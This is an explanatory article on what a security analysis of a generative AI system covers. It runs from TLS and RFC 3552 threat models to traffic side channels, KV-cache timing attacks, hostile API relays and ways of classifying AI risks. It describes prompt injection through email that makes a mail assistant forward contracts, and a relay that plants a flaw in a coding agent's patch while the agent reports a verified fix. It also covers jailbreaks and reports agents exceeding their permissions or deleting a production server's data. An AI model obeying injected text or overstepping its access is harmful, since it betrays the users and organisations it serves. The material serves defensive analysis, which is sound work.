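# What a security analysis of a generative AI system should cover: from encrypted connections to model behaviour and outputs

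## What a security analysis is and how its scope is set

A security analysis establishes what in a system needs protection, who might attack it and how, and which of those attacks the system withstands. Engineers carry one out when they design a product, customers ask for one before they buy, and the people who write internet standards require one for every new protocol. No analysis can cover every danger, so the analysts choose which ones to consider, and readers need to know what they chose in order to interpret a good result.

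Analysts can disagree about the scope of a security analysis for generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code on request. One analyst may examine only the encrypted connection and the servers behind it, because security teams have always examined those parts. Another may also examine the AI model: what private information it reveals, whether its answers are true, what hostile text can make it do, and what harm users could do with its help.

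### The basic vocabulary

An *asset* is whatever an organisation wants to protect, such as customer records, money or a working service. An *adversary*, or attacker, is a person or group who sets out to harm it. Analysts usually sort harms by which of three properties they damage. *Confidentiality* means data stays secret from people who have no right to it. *Integrity* means nobody alters data, or the way a system works, without permission. *Availability* means the system works when its legitimate users need it. An attacker who copies a mailbox breaks its confidentiality, one who rewrites an invoice in it breaks its integrity, and one who crashes the mail server by flooding it with traffic breaks its availability.

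A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a property the system is meant to have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the word more widely. Its glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, and covers those that a "threat source" could either exploit or trigger. NIST's *threat source* entry includes both deliberate attacks and situations that trigger a weakness by accident. The difference matters for AI because a model can give a damaging answer with no attacker involved, and that fault could count as a vulnerability only under the wider definition.

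Whether a weakness breaks a promise depends on what the maker promised. Some makers write this down as a list of security boundaries. A *security boundary* is a line between parties or privileges that the maker promises the system will enforce. Crispin Cowan, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports that Mark Russinovich of Microsoft defines it as a wall that code and data can cross only when a security policy authorises it. Microsoft publishes a list of security boundaries for Windows, last revised in May 2026. The list includes the line between two users of one computer, since neither should be able to read or alter the other's data without authorisation. It leaves out the line between an administrator and the kernel, the innermost part of the system, because administrators already control the machine and can switch its protections off.

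Microsoft treats a component as a security boundary only if the company has named it as one. When someone reports a flaw, its staff ask whether the flaw violates the purpose of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough for a security update. By default, they issue an update only if both answers are yes. Microsoft therefore settles much of what counts as a security problem in Windows before anyone finds a flaw.

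### What a threat model names and what it rules out

Much of the settled thinking about scope comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs, and every RFC must contain a section on security. Those sections had often been weak, so *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), usually called RFC 3552, set out what a good one needs.

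A *threat model*, as Rescorla and Korver define it, describes the information, computing power and control of the system that designers assume an attacker has. It identifies the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rules others out of scope, since an attacker with enough determination and resources can break nearly any system. An RFC must therefore state which attacks it leaves out "(and why!)", which of the remaining attacks the protocol is open to, and which it resists. It should also describe the risk that remains once the defences are in place.

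If a protocol runs on top of a lower-level security protocol, RFC 3552 requires its specification to do more than say so. The specification must state what protection the lower level provides and what properties the combined system then has. By that standard, an AI vendor who answers a question about security with "all traffic is encrypted" has described only one part of the product's security and still has to explain the properties of the whole system.

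Rescorla and Korver also divide security into two parts. *Communication security* protects data travelling between machines, so that outsiders cannot read it, nobody can alter it unnoticed, and each side can be sure whom it is dealing with. *System security* protects the machines and the data on them, so that only authorised people use them, for the purposes the owners intend, and the machines stay available. The two overlap, but a designer can provide either one without the other. For example, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protocol for encrypting connections, protects an email while it travels but not once it reaches the recipient's mailbox.

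System security, as Rescorla and Korver describe it, also covers misbehaviour by insiders. They distinguish unauthorised usage, by people with no right to use the system, from inappropriate usage, by authorised users who do things the rules don't allow. Their example is an employee who may send mail but not viruses.

In their threat model for the internet, Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network, and can read every packet of data, remove or change packets without detection, and insert forged ones. They assume that the machines at the two ends are sound, because defending against an attack when one of them has already been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult". They make an exception where the loss of a single machine would bring down everything that depends on it, as with a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the identity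 of websites). In that case, they consider it appropriate to examine the machine and its physical protection as well.

The current TLS standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), still uses this model, taking its attacker from RFC 3552. Arkko and Farrell (2020) tried to widen the model in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*. They argued that a model built around communication no longer entirely matched reality, and that designers should also consider a party at the other end who is compromised, malicious or simply has interests that differ from the user's. The IETF now lists their draft as expired. Its official guidance, *BCP 72*, consists of RFC 3552 and one narrower document about numeric identifiers.

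The assumption that the end machines are sound is harder to rely on with an AI service, for a reason none of these writers considered. Even if the server is free of intruders, fully patched and honestly run, the program on it may still act against its user, because text directs what the program does, and some of that text comes from strangers. Eric Rescorla has since taken up this problem himself in a working draft on AI security policy, signed ekr (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to secure agentic AI systems completely, and he regards any third-party input as potentially malicious.

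### A mail assistant in five layers

A company might give its staff a mail assistant that reads the messages in an employee's mailbox, answers questions about them and can send mail on the employee's behalf. The assistant is built around a *language model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

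Suppose an employee asks when a supplier expects to be paid. The assistant's software first searches the mailbox for relevant messages, a step known as retrieval. It then assembles one long text that begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, followed by the retrieved messages and the employee's question. NIST's *prompt extraction* entry describes the system prompt as normally hidden from the user. The model receives the whole text as a single sequence of tokens and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to send a message with a given text to a given address. The software carries out any such request and logs it.

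Using tools makes the assistant an *agent*. The US military's glossary at ai.mil defines a language model agent as any program that relies on such a model for complex tasks requiring planning and external tools. In its guidance on the risks of agents, Google calls the step where incoming text passes to the agent's reasoning a critical security juncture, because the system must distinguish a trusted user's commands from untrusted data at that step. Once the employee's question and a stranger's message are tokens in the same sequence, nothing separates them as strongly as Windows separates one user from another.

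The parts of the assistant fall into five layers, each of which raises its own questions.

| Layer | What it contains in the mail assistant | A question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encrypted links between the employee's computer, the assistant, the mail server and the model | Can anyone on the network read or change the traffic? |
| Hosting | Servers, storage, accounts and ordinary software | Can an outsider log in, or exploit an unpatched flaw? |
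| Application | System prompt, mailbox search, the tool that sends mail, logs | Which messages can the assistant open, and what can it send without asking? |
| Model | The language model and what it learned in training | How does it respond to a hostile message? |
| Output and use | Answers, sent mail and what people do with them | What follows if an answer is false, or if the user means harm? |

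Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI instead uses three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application and the usage. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, uses five: business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider. Both schemes are meant to establish which company is responsible for what, which is why neither gives the connection its own layer. CoSAI assigns encryption in transit to the platform provider, along with the servers. When setting the scope of an analysis, the connection should be treated separately because the narrowest analyses stop there.

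CoSAI describes a case that shows why an analyst needs to examine several layers at once. An attacker uses prompt injection, meaning text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, to get personal data out of a database through a company's customer chatbot. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for the isolation between customers that limits the damage. The application's developer should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data, and the company that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could reach. CoSAI says that without this division of responsibility, each party blames the next. An analysis confined to hosting would have examined only one of these four failures.

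*Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) maps known attacks onto the training process, the model's behaviour, retrieval, the software that coordinates the parts, and live use. It concludes that many of the risks are structural rather than caused by faulty settings, which limits what an organisation can achieve by guarding the perimeter or writing policies.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the company commissions a review of the first two layers, and it finds no faults. Every connection uses current TLS with valid certificates. Staff log in with strong authentication and cannot open each other's accounts. The servers run fully patched software, and hired testers have failed to break in. An attacker on the network gets nothing, and the machines at both ends are uncompromised, as RFC 3552 assumes.

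The reviewers still cannot tell the company who else sees its mail. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider receives the employee's question and the retrieved messages in readable form, because its server is one end of the encrypted connection. The provider's policies and system design, which cannot be verified from a certificate, determine how long it keeps this data, which of its staff can look at it and whether it uses the data to train later models.

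The analysis should also cover what the application logs. Suppose a message with an embarrassing attachment is sent under an employee's name. The login records show that the employee was signed in, but not whether the employee asked for the message or the assistant acted on a sentence in someone else's email. Unless the application logged the full text that the model received, investigators may never find out which happened.

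The assistant may also make mistakes when all the data arrives intact and no adversary is involved. For example, it might tell the employee that payment is due on the 30th when the supplier wrote the 13th, causing the company to pay late.

An outsider can email the company and include a line telling the assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. The mail system will deliver it. Rescorla and Korver wrote in 2003 that the mail protocol cannot distinguish spam from other messages, because the difference is "almost entirely social". They added that receiving mail servers cannot realistically reject unauthenticated senders, because most senders are unauthenticated and internet mail would stop working. The same holds for a message written to steer an AI assistant, so anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of the model.

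Finally, an employee authorised to use the assistant could have it write fraudulent payment reminders, each tailored to a customer whose letters the assistant has processed. A stronger login would not prevent this. It is inappropriate usage as RFC 3552 defines it, except that the assistant does the skilled part of the work.

Adding a second, AI-specific review would close some of these gaps. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts attackers' goals against generative AI into breaches of availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse as a fourth. It covers both the hostile message and the fraudulent reminders. But NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, and it excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A company could therefore pass one review based on RFC 3552 and another based on NIST's taxonomy, although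 neither covered the wrong payment date. NIST states its exclusions, so readers know to look elsewhere for what it leaves out. The reviewers of the mail assistant should do the same, because a manager who reads only the word "secure" will assume it covers all five layers.

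## What transport security guarantees and what it leaves exposed

The attacks described here work without breaking the encryption of the connection between a user and an AI service. Some work because an observer can learn a lot from the size and timing of encrypted messages, and others because the connection ends at a company whose role the user may not have considered.

### How TLS protects a chat session

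When an employee opens a chat service, the browser and the server first perform a handshake. The browser sends a list of the ciphers it supports and a fresh public value for agreeing on a key. The server picks a cipher and replies with a public value of its own. Each side combines the other's public value with a secret number that it never sends, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper who has seen both public values cannot feasibly compute the key.

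The browser still has to check whose server it has agreed a key with. The server sends a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, confirming that a public key belongs to the provider's domain. The server also signs the record of the handshake with the matching private key. The browser checks the domain name and both signatures, and ends the connection if any check fails. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot sign the handshake without the server's private key.

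After the handshake, the two sides exchange *records*, which are chunks of encrypted data. Each record carries a tag that the sender computes from the key and the contents. If someone on the network changes a single bit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the record. Both sides also number their records, so the receiver can detect if an attacker replays or reorders them.

TLS prevents someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi from reading the question, altering the answer or posing as the provider. This protection ends at the machine that decrypts the records. An observer on the network can still see the addresses of the two machines and the timing and length of each encrypted record. The TLS standard lets a sender disguise the length with padding, but leaves the application to decide when to add padding and how much.

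### Why a streamed answer leaks

Modern ciphers keep the length of what they encrypt. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. If a server sends a long document in one piece, the observer learns roughly how long it is and little else. A chat service sends its answer in many pieces. Since a complete answer can take many seconds, most services *stream* it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The observer then has a long series of lengths and arrival times, each for only a few letters of text.

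*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates token lengths from packet sizes for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's web chatbot, every packet held one token plus 102 fixed bytes, so subtracting 102 from the packet size gave the token's length. DeepSeek's API, the interface that other programs use, put up to three tokens in a packet, with about 264 fixed bytes per token. An 804-byte packet therefore held three tokens totalling 12 characters. DeepSeek splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", giving lengths of 5 and 7, while OpenAI's GPT splits it into "se", "ver" and "ability", giving 2, 3 and 7.

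Timing can also reveal information about the answer. Many providers speed up their models with *speculative decoding*, in which the system drafts several tokens using little computation and the main model then checks them all in one step. The main model accepts more of the drafted tokens when the text is predictable, so tokens arrive in bursts whose size depends on what the answer says.

Researchers began exploiting these patterns in 2024. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn a series of token lengths into plausible sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, this attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. Carlini and Nasr used the timing variations that speculative decoding causes. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated the number of tokens in an answer from the total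 response time alone. Because some languages take more tokens than others, that number can reveal the target language of a user's translation.

### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to identify conversations about one sensitive subject, an easier task than recovering text. They assumed an attacker who records traffic but does not interfere with it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi.

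They chose the legality of money laundering as their subject, had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They added spaces at random places to make each query unique, so that a provider's stored answers would not distort the timing. From each response they kept only the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest, and tested them on 20 phrasings held back from training.

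Three measures describe how well this worked. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject. *Recall* is the share of all conversations about the subject that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags only the clearest cases will have high precision and low recall, and lowering its threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here, because nearly half of the collected conversations were about money laundering.

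McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models gave scores above 98%, but their model-by-model results show 13 at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. The lowest was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Record sizes revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100.0%, and timing alone gave 64.3%.

In real traffic, conversations about money laundering would be rare. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the subject, so that about 100 in a million would be targets. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall, which means the attacker would flag 5 to 20 of those targets with no false positives and miss the other 80 to 95. Beyond that, results differ widely between models.

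| Model and host | Recall | Targets found | False alarms in a million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 50% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 20% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 50% | 50 | about 430 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 20% | 20 | about 5,000 | 0.4% |

The projections with zero false alarms need caution. The figures are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,300 scales up to about 430 in a million, which would explain why GPT-4.1-mini's precision falls from 100% to 10.5%. A precision of 100% would then mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 780, or about 1,300 false alarms in a million conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also point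 out that their classifiers kept improving with more training data and that an attacker could watch the same person over several conversations. The experiment is strong evidence that traffic reveals the subject of a conversation, but weaker evidence that anyone could already search a whole country's traffic without many false accusations.

### Defences and their gaps

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. They chose GPT-4o-mini for the comparison because it was highly vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models.

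| Defence | How it works | AUPRC before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Mixes in fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The remaining scores look high, but they come from data in which nearly half the conversations were targets. Targets are rarer in practice, where McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. Fixed-size packets sent at a constant rate would protect more, but they would slow answers and waste bandwidth.

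The internet company Cloudflare had already added padding in March 2024, in response to the attack on token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any provider responded with a fix. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

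A provider's padding protects only the connection the provider applies it to. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of building an AI application and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves. Many companies build their own chat window on top of a vendor's API. The vendor may batch or pad what it sends to the company's server, but that server often passes the answer to the user's browser token by token. In one test, an attacker trying to sort medical conversations into ten categories succeeded 73% of the time with traffic from the GPT-4o API and 92% with traffic from a chatbot built on top of a GPT model.

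Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and stores many conversations and their traffic. Given a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the stored conversations with the most similar traffic and has a language model write an answer that fits both these matches and the observed lengths. A second model guesses the victim's question from that answer. The attacker sends the guess to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the better matches. On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. The main tests used medical and legal questions from collections that the attacker could sample beforehand, which helps the attacker considerably. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method also worked on less uniform data.

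An agent's encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of task it is doing, because the agent calls the model many times during the task. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs or analysing contracts. From one agent's traffic, their classifier identified the kind of task correctly 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave the classifier the whole team's traffic but removed everything related to size, it still reached 54% and 59%, so padding would not hide what the agents were doing. These figures come from a laboratory setup in which the agents all used a small open model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier chose only among ten kinds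 of task it already knew. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one form of teamwork and tested it on the other.

### When the attacker is another customer

The attacks described so far require a position on the network, but another kind requires only an account with the same provider. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first token. Servers store the intermediate results in a *KV cache* and reuse them when another request begins with the same tokens, so that the answer starts sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can test guesses about what another has written by measuring the delay before the answer starts.

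*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes how an attacker can work out a victim's prompt by timing replies. The attacker knows or guesses how the prompt begins, adds a candidate for the next word and measures the time to the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests that the victim's prompt continued with that word, so the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next. A competitor who knew a company's standard contract might work out the price in it this way. Yan and Zhang assume that TLS and user authentication both work, but neither prevents the attack, because the attacker receives only replies to their own requests.

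A provider can stop this by giving each customer a separate cache. In Yan and Zhang's tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, separate caches made ordinary users wait about 45% longer for the first token at moderate load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations users try after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays its replies so that they look as if the cache had held nothing useful. This reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of guessing, although the first few probes, made before the limit is reached, still reveal some information.

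### Relays and what they can change

Many users connect to model providers through a *relay*, also known as a router or gateway, which offers many providers' models through one account, often at a lower price or in regions that a provider does not serve. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the relay ends the user's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider. Both connections are encrypted and both certificates are valid, but the relay holds the prompt, the answer and any passwords they contain in readable form. TLS assures the user that the answer was not altered after it left the relay, but not that the relay passed on what the model wrote.

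The consequences are most serious for agents, because they act on the answers they receive. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile relay that lets the model answer normally, then changes one field containing an action the agent will carry out, such as an edit to a file. The relay can then have the same model reword the surrounding text, at the user's expense, so that the style matches. In one case, a coding agent was repairing Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The model had written a line that made text from strangers harmless before displaying it. The relay replaced it with one that marked the text as already safe, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. The agent applied the edit, all the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

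Luo and colleagues repeated this on 12 Django bugs with five models. The patches failed a hidden security test in 69% of the tampered runs, compared with 10.5% of runs with an honest relay. They passed the ordinary tests in about half of the tampered runs, only slightly less often than with an honest relay. On a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the planted weakness.

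Luo and colleagues ran the relay themselves, so these figures show what a hostile operator can achieve, not how many operators try it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. Nine injected malicious code, and 17 touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait. Two waited for particular conditions before attacking, which makes them hard to catch with a short test.

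A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined 20 relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the study chose services with public prices and ordinary payment methods, and sent harmless requests that contained nothing worth stealing. It did find other irregularities. Four relays returned requests to use a tool although the user had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of these five, and it had charged for the extra tokens. Nine of the 20 relays gave measurably different answers from the official service for at least one model. The cause could be a cheaper model, added instructions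 or different settings, and a customer cannot tell which.

Even an honest operator can lose control of a relay. Luo and colleagues cite the example of LiteLLM, a popular relay program into which attackers inserted malicious code.

### Signed responses

Checks on the user's own machine do not solve the problem. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that neither a list of permitted actions nor review by a second language model gave a robust defence. A malicious edit can look like reasonable code, so the agent needs evidence of where the edit came from.

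Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of a response that determine what the agent does, namely the name and arguments of each tool call and the model's reason for stopping. The signature covers

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn in the conversation, q the user's request and c the part of the response that the agent will carry out. The function κ puts the data into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by a relay does not invalidate the signature, and H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing an old response. A small program next to the agent recomputes these values and blocks the action if they do not match. This program must know in advance that the provider signs its responses, since a relay could otherwise remove the signature and pretend there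 had never been one.

In their tests, the scheme rejected every tampered response, accepted all 694 genuine ones in one benchmark and added about 3 milliseconds per call. However, it doesn't sign ordinary prose, so if a relay changed the payment date in a mail assistant's answer, the employee would see the wrong date and the check would not detect the change. The scheme also requires providers to take part, and Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that none enforced integrity between the model and the user.

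Xie and colleagues' approach needs no help from the provider. It runs the part of the relay that handles readable text inside an *enclave*, a region of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Before sending anything, the user's software checks a hardware-backed statement of exactly which code the enclave is running. This adds about 6 milliseconds per request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, so the leaks from streaming remain. Signatures also have limits. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing responses across several relays, states that its signature does not prove that an answer is true, that no hidden prompt exists or that a particular model produced it.

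### The model's part in a leak on the wire

The traffic leaks are hard to attribute to a single layer, because both the host and the model affect them. In McDonald and Bar Or's results, GPT-4o-mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4% when Microsoft did, so the way a host delivers the text matters. Pouryousef and colleagues ran two versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, one with further training in scientific reasoning. Their classifier recognised the two from encrypted traffic in 100% and 96.7% of cases, although they shared an architecture. The further training had changed what the model wrote, which changed the sizes and timing of the packets.

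A review of certificates and ciphers would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. Replacing the model or switching on speculative decoding can change how much an eavesdropper learns, even if the TLS settings stay the same. RFC 3552's demand that designers describe the properties of the combined system therefore applies even to a review that covers only the connection. Reviewers need to record real streamed answers, measure what the traffic reveals, and repeat the measurement when the model or the way it runs changes. If they don't, they should list this kind of eavesdropping as out of scope.

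## Four tests for whether a risk is a security risk

An eavesdropper who works out the subject of a chat from packet sizes is clearly a security problem. Other failures of AI systems are harder to classify, and the label matters because organisations use it to assign money, staff and rules. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices in 2014, although manufacturers already had to manage the devices' safety risks.

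People who write about AI risk draw the line between safety and security in several ways, which come down to four tests.

### The tests

Under the *intent test*, a risk is a security risk if someone causes the failure on purpose. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, build their definitions on this test. For them, a safe AI system avoids unintended harm, and a secure one withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Suppose it gives a payment date, and noise on the line turns the 13th into the 30th. Alice can guard against this with a checksum,

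S = CRC(m)

which is a short number computed from the message m by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation and rejects the message if his result differs. But if Eve wants the payment to arrive late, she can change the date and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code,

S = MAC(m, k)

which also depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob hold. The tags on TLS records do the same job. The wrong date does the same damage in both cases, but the defence that catches noise is useless against Eve.

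The *protection test* is based on the direction of the harm. Security protects the system from the world, and safety protects the world from the system. Qi and colleagues describe the traditional aims of the two fields this way, as does *Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) of the software company Red Hat. A thief who copies a model's training data harms the system, while a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian harms the world. One kind of harm can lead to the other, as when an attacker takes over the car and crashes it.

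Under the *property test*, a risk is a security risk if it breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability, by whatever mechanism. Qi and colleagues apply confidentiality to training data, system prompts and users' conversations, and integrity to the way the system works, including its *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They discuss breaches by adversaries, but the test also covers accidental breaches, because a fault can expose confidential information too. This fits NIST's broad definition of a vulnerability, which includes weaknesses that an accident can trigger.

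Under the *boundary test*, a risk is a security risk if someone or something crosses a security boundary, such as the one between two Windows users. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) gives a more general version that is common in computing. A policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. Under this version, a provider could make any unwanted answer a security breach by forbidding it, so the narrower version is more useful for sorting cases.

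### Six cases

In this table, "yes" means that the test makes the case a security matter.

| Case | Intent | Protection | Property | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user coaxes rude text out of a chatbot | Yes | Depends | Depends | No |
| A stranger's email hijacks the mail assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest user gets a false drug dose | No | No | No | No |
| A memorised phone number appears unprompted | No | No | Yes | Depends |
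| An expert gets attack code without any trick | Depends | No | No | No |
| An agent exceeds its permissions with no attacker present | No | Depends | Yes | Yes |

The tests agree on only two cases. If a stranger's email makes the mail assistant forward contracts, someone has deliberately attacked the system, confidential documents have leaked, and an outsider has acted with an employee's privileges. In the case of the false drug dose, nobody meant any harm, tampered with anything or gained access to anything, and the system harmed the user. Lin and colleagues cite wrong medical advice as an example of a safety failure. Such advice could still kill someone, so a risk is not minor just because it is classified as "not security".

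The user who coaxes out rude text is using a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to break its provider's rules. The user does this on purpose, although Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area where casual users provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. The protection and property tests depend on whether the safeguard itself counts as something to protect. Qi and colleagues argue that it is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then writes. They are answering critics of jailbreak research, who often object that jailbreaks are harmless in practice because the bomb instructions a jailbroken model gives are naive and unworkable. They add that studying such failures early prepares developers for more capable models. Their argument is stronger if the same jailbreak would also make the model give dangerous help than if the safeguard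 only enforces politeness.

The boundary test gives a clearer result for jailbreaking. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a jailbreaker as an authenticated user whose objective is not one the agent may pursue. That user breaks a rule but gains no access to anyone else's data or privileges.

Something close to the phone number case happened in June 2025, when a user asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and it gave out a private individual's number. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an incident database entry, classifies this as a malfunction. The model may have memorised the number or produced digits that happened to belong to someone. If it memorised a private number, it broke confidentiality without any attacker, so the case is a security matter under the property test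 alone. The boundary test depends on what the provider promised. Providers promise to keep one customer's conversations from another, but the owner of the number may never have been a customer.

In the attack code case, an expert plainly asks for a program that exploits a known flaw, and the model writes it. The AI system works as designed and reveals no secrets or anything that belongs to another customer. The harm, if any, falls on whoever the expert attacks later. Lin and colleagues' work supports two answers under the intent test. Their formal definition of AI security covers attacks on the AI system, which the expert has not attacked. But their examples of security work on chatbots include preventing people from intentionally misusing them to generate malicious code. Even on that wider reading, the answer depends on what the expert plans to do. A tester hired to find flaws and a criminal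 can send the same request, so the provider cannot classify the case from the conversation.

An agent can also exceed its permissions when nobody is attacking it. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) discusses a real example, OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intent test excludes such cases, but the owner of the affected system still has to deal with an unauthorised entry. The result of the protection test depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system is the agent alone, the agent has harmed the world outside it. If the system is a company's whole network, including the agent, the company needs protection from one of its own parts, much as it does from an employee who misuses an account.

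The boundary test can miss damage done by an agent acting within its permissions. Tom's Hardware reported, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, that an agent wiped a finished season from a production server. The agent had been given access to that server, so it crossed no boundary, but the producers still lost months of work. The property test would count the deletion as a loss of availability. An analyst who uses only the boundary test also needs to ask whether the agent should have had so much access.

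### Worst cases and averages

Security and safety specialists also tend to measure risk differently. Safety engineers often estimate how frequently a system fails in normal use. If input x occurs with probability P(x) and causes a loss L(x), they try to reduce the average loss,

Σ P(x) · L(x)

where the sum covers all the inputs the system is likely to meet. Security engineers assume that an attacker will choose the input, so they try to reduce

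max L(x)

over all the inputs the attacker is able to send. How often an input occurs by chance no longer matters.

Suppose the mail assistant obeys instructions from outsiders only when they follow an odd string of characters found in one in a million ordinary emails. The flaw would rarely show up in normal mail, but an attacker who knows the string can put it in every message. Qi and colleagues write that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times "might be 100% exploited by an attacker controlling the route". They make a similar point about safety training. Developers collect many forbidden requests and train the model to refuse them. This makes failures on similar requests less likely, but attackers look for requests the developers did not think of.

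The attacker in this example controls the rare event completely. Sometimes the attacker does not, because a model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request many times before it complies. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. That is a lot of work for a person typing each request, but it might not be if a program sends them.

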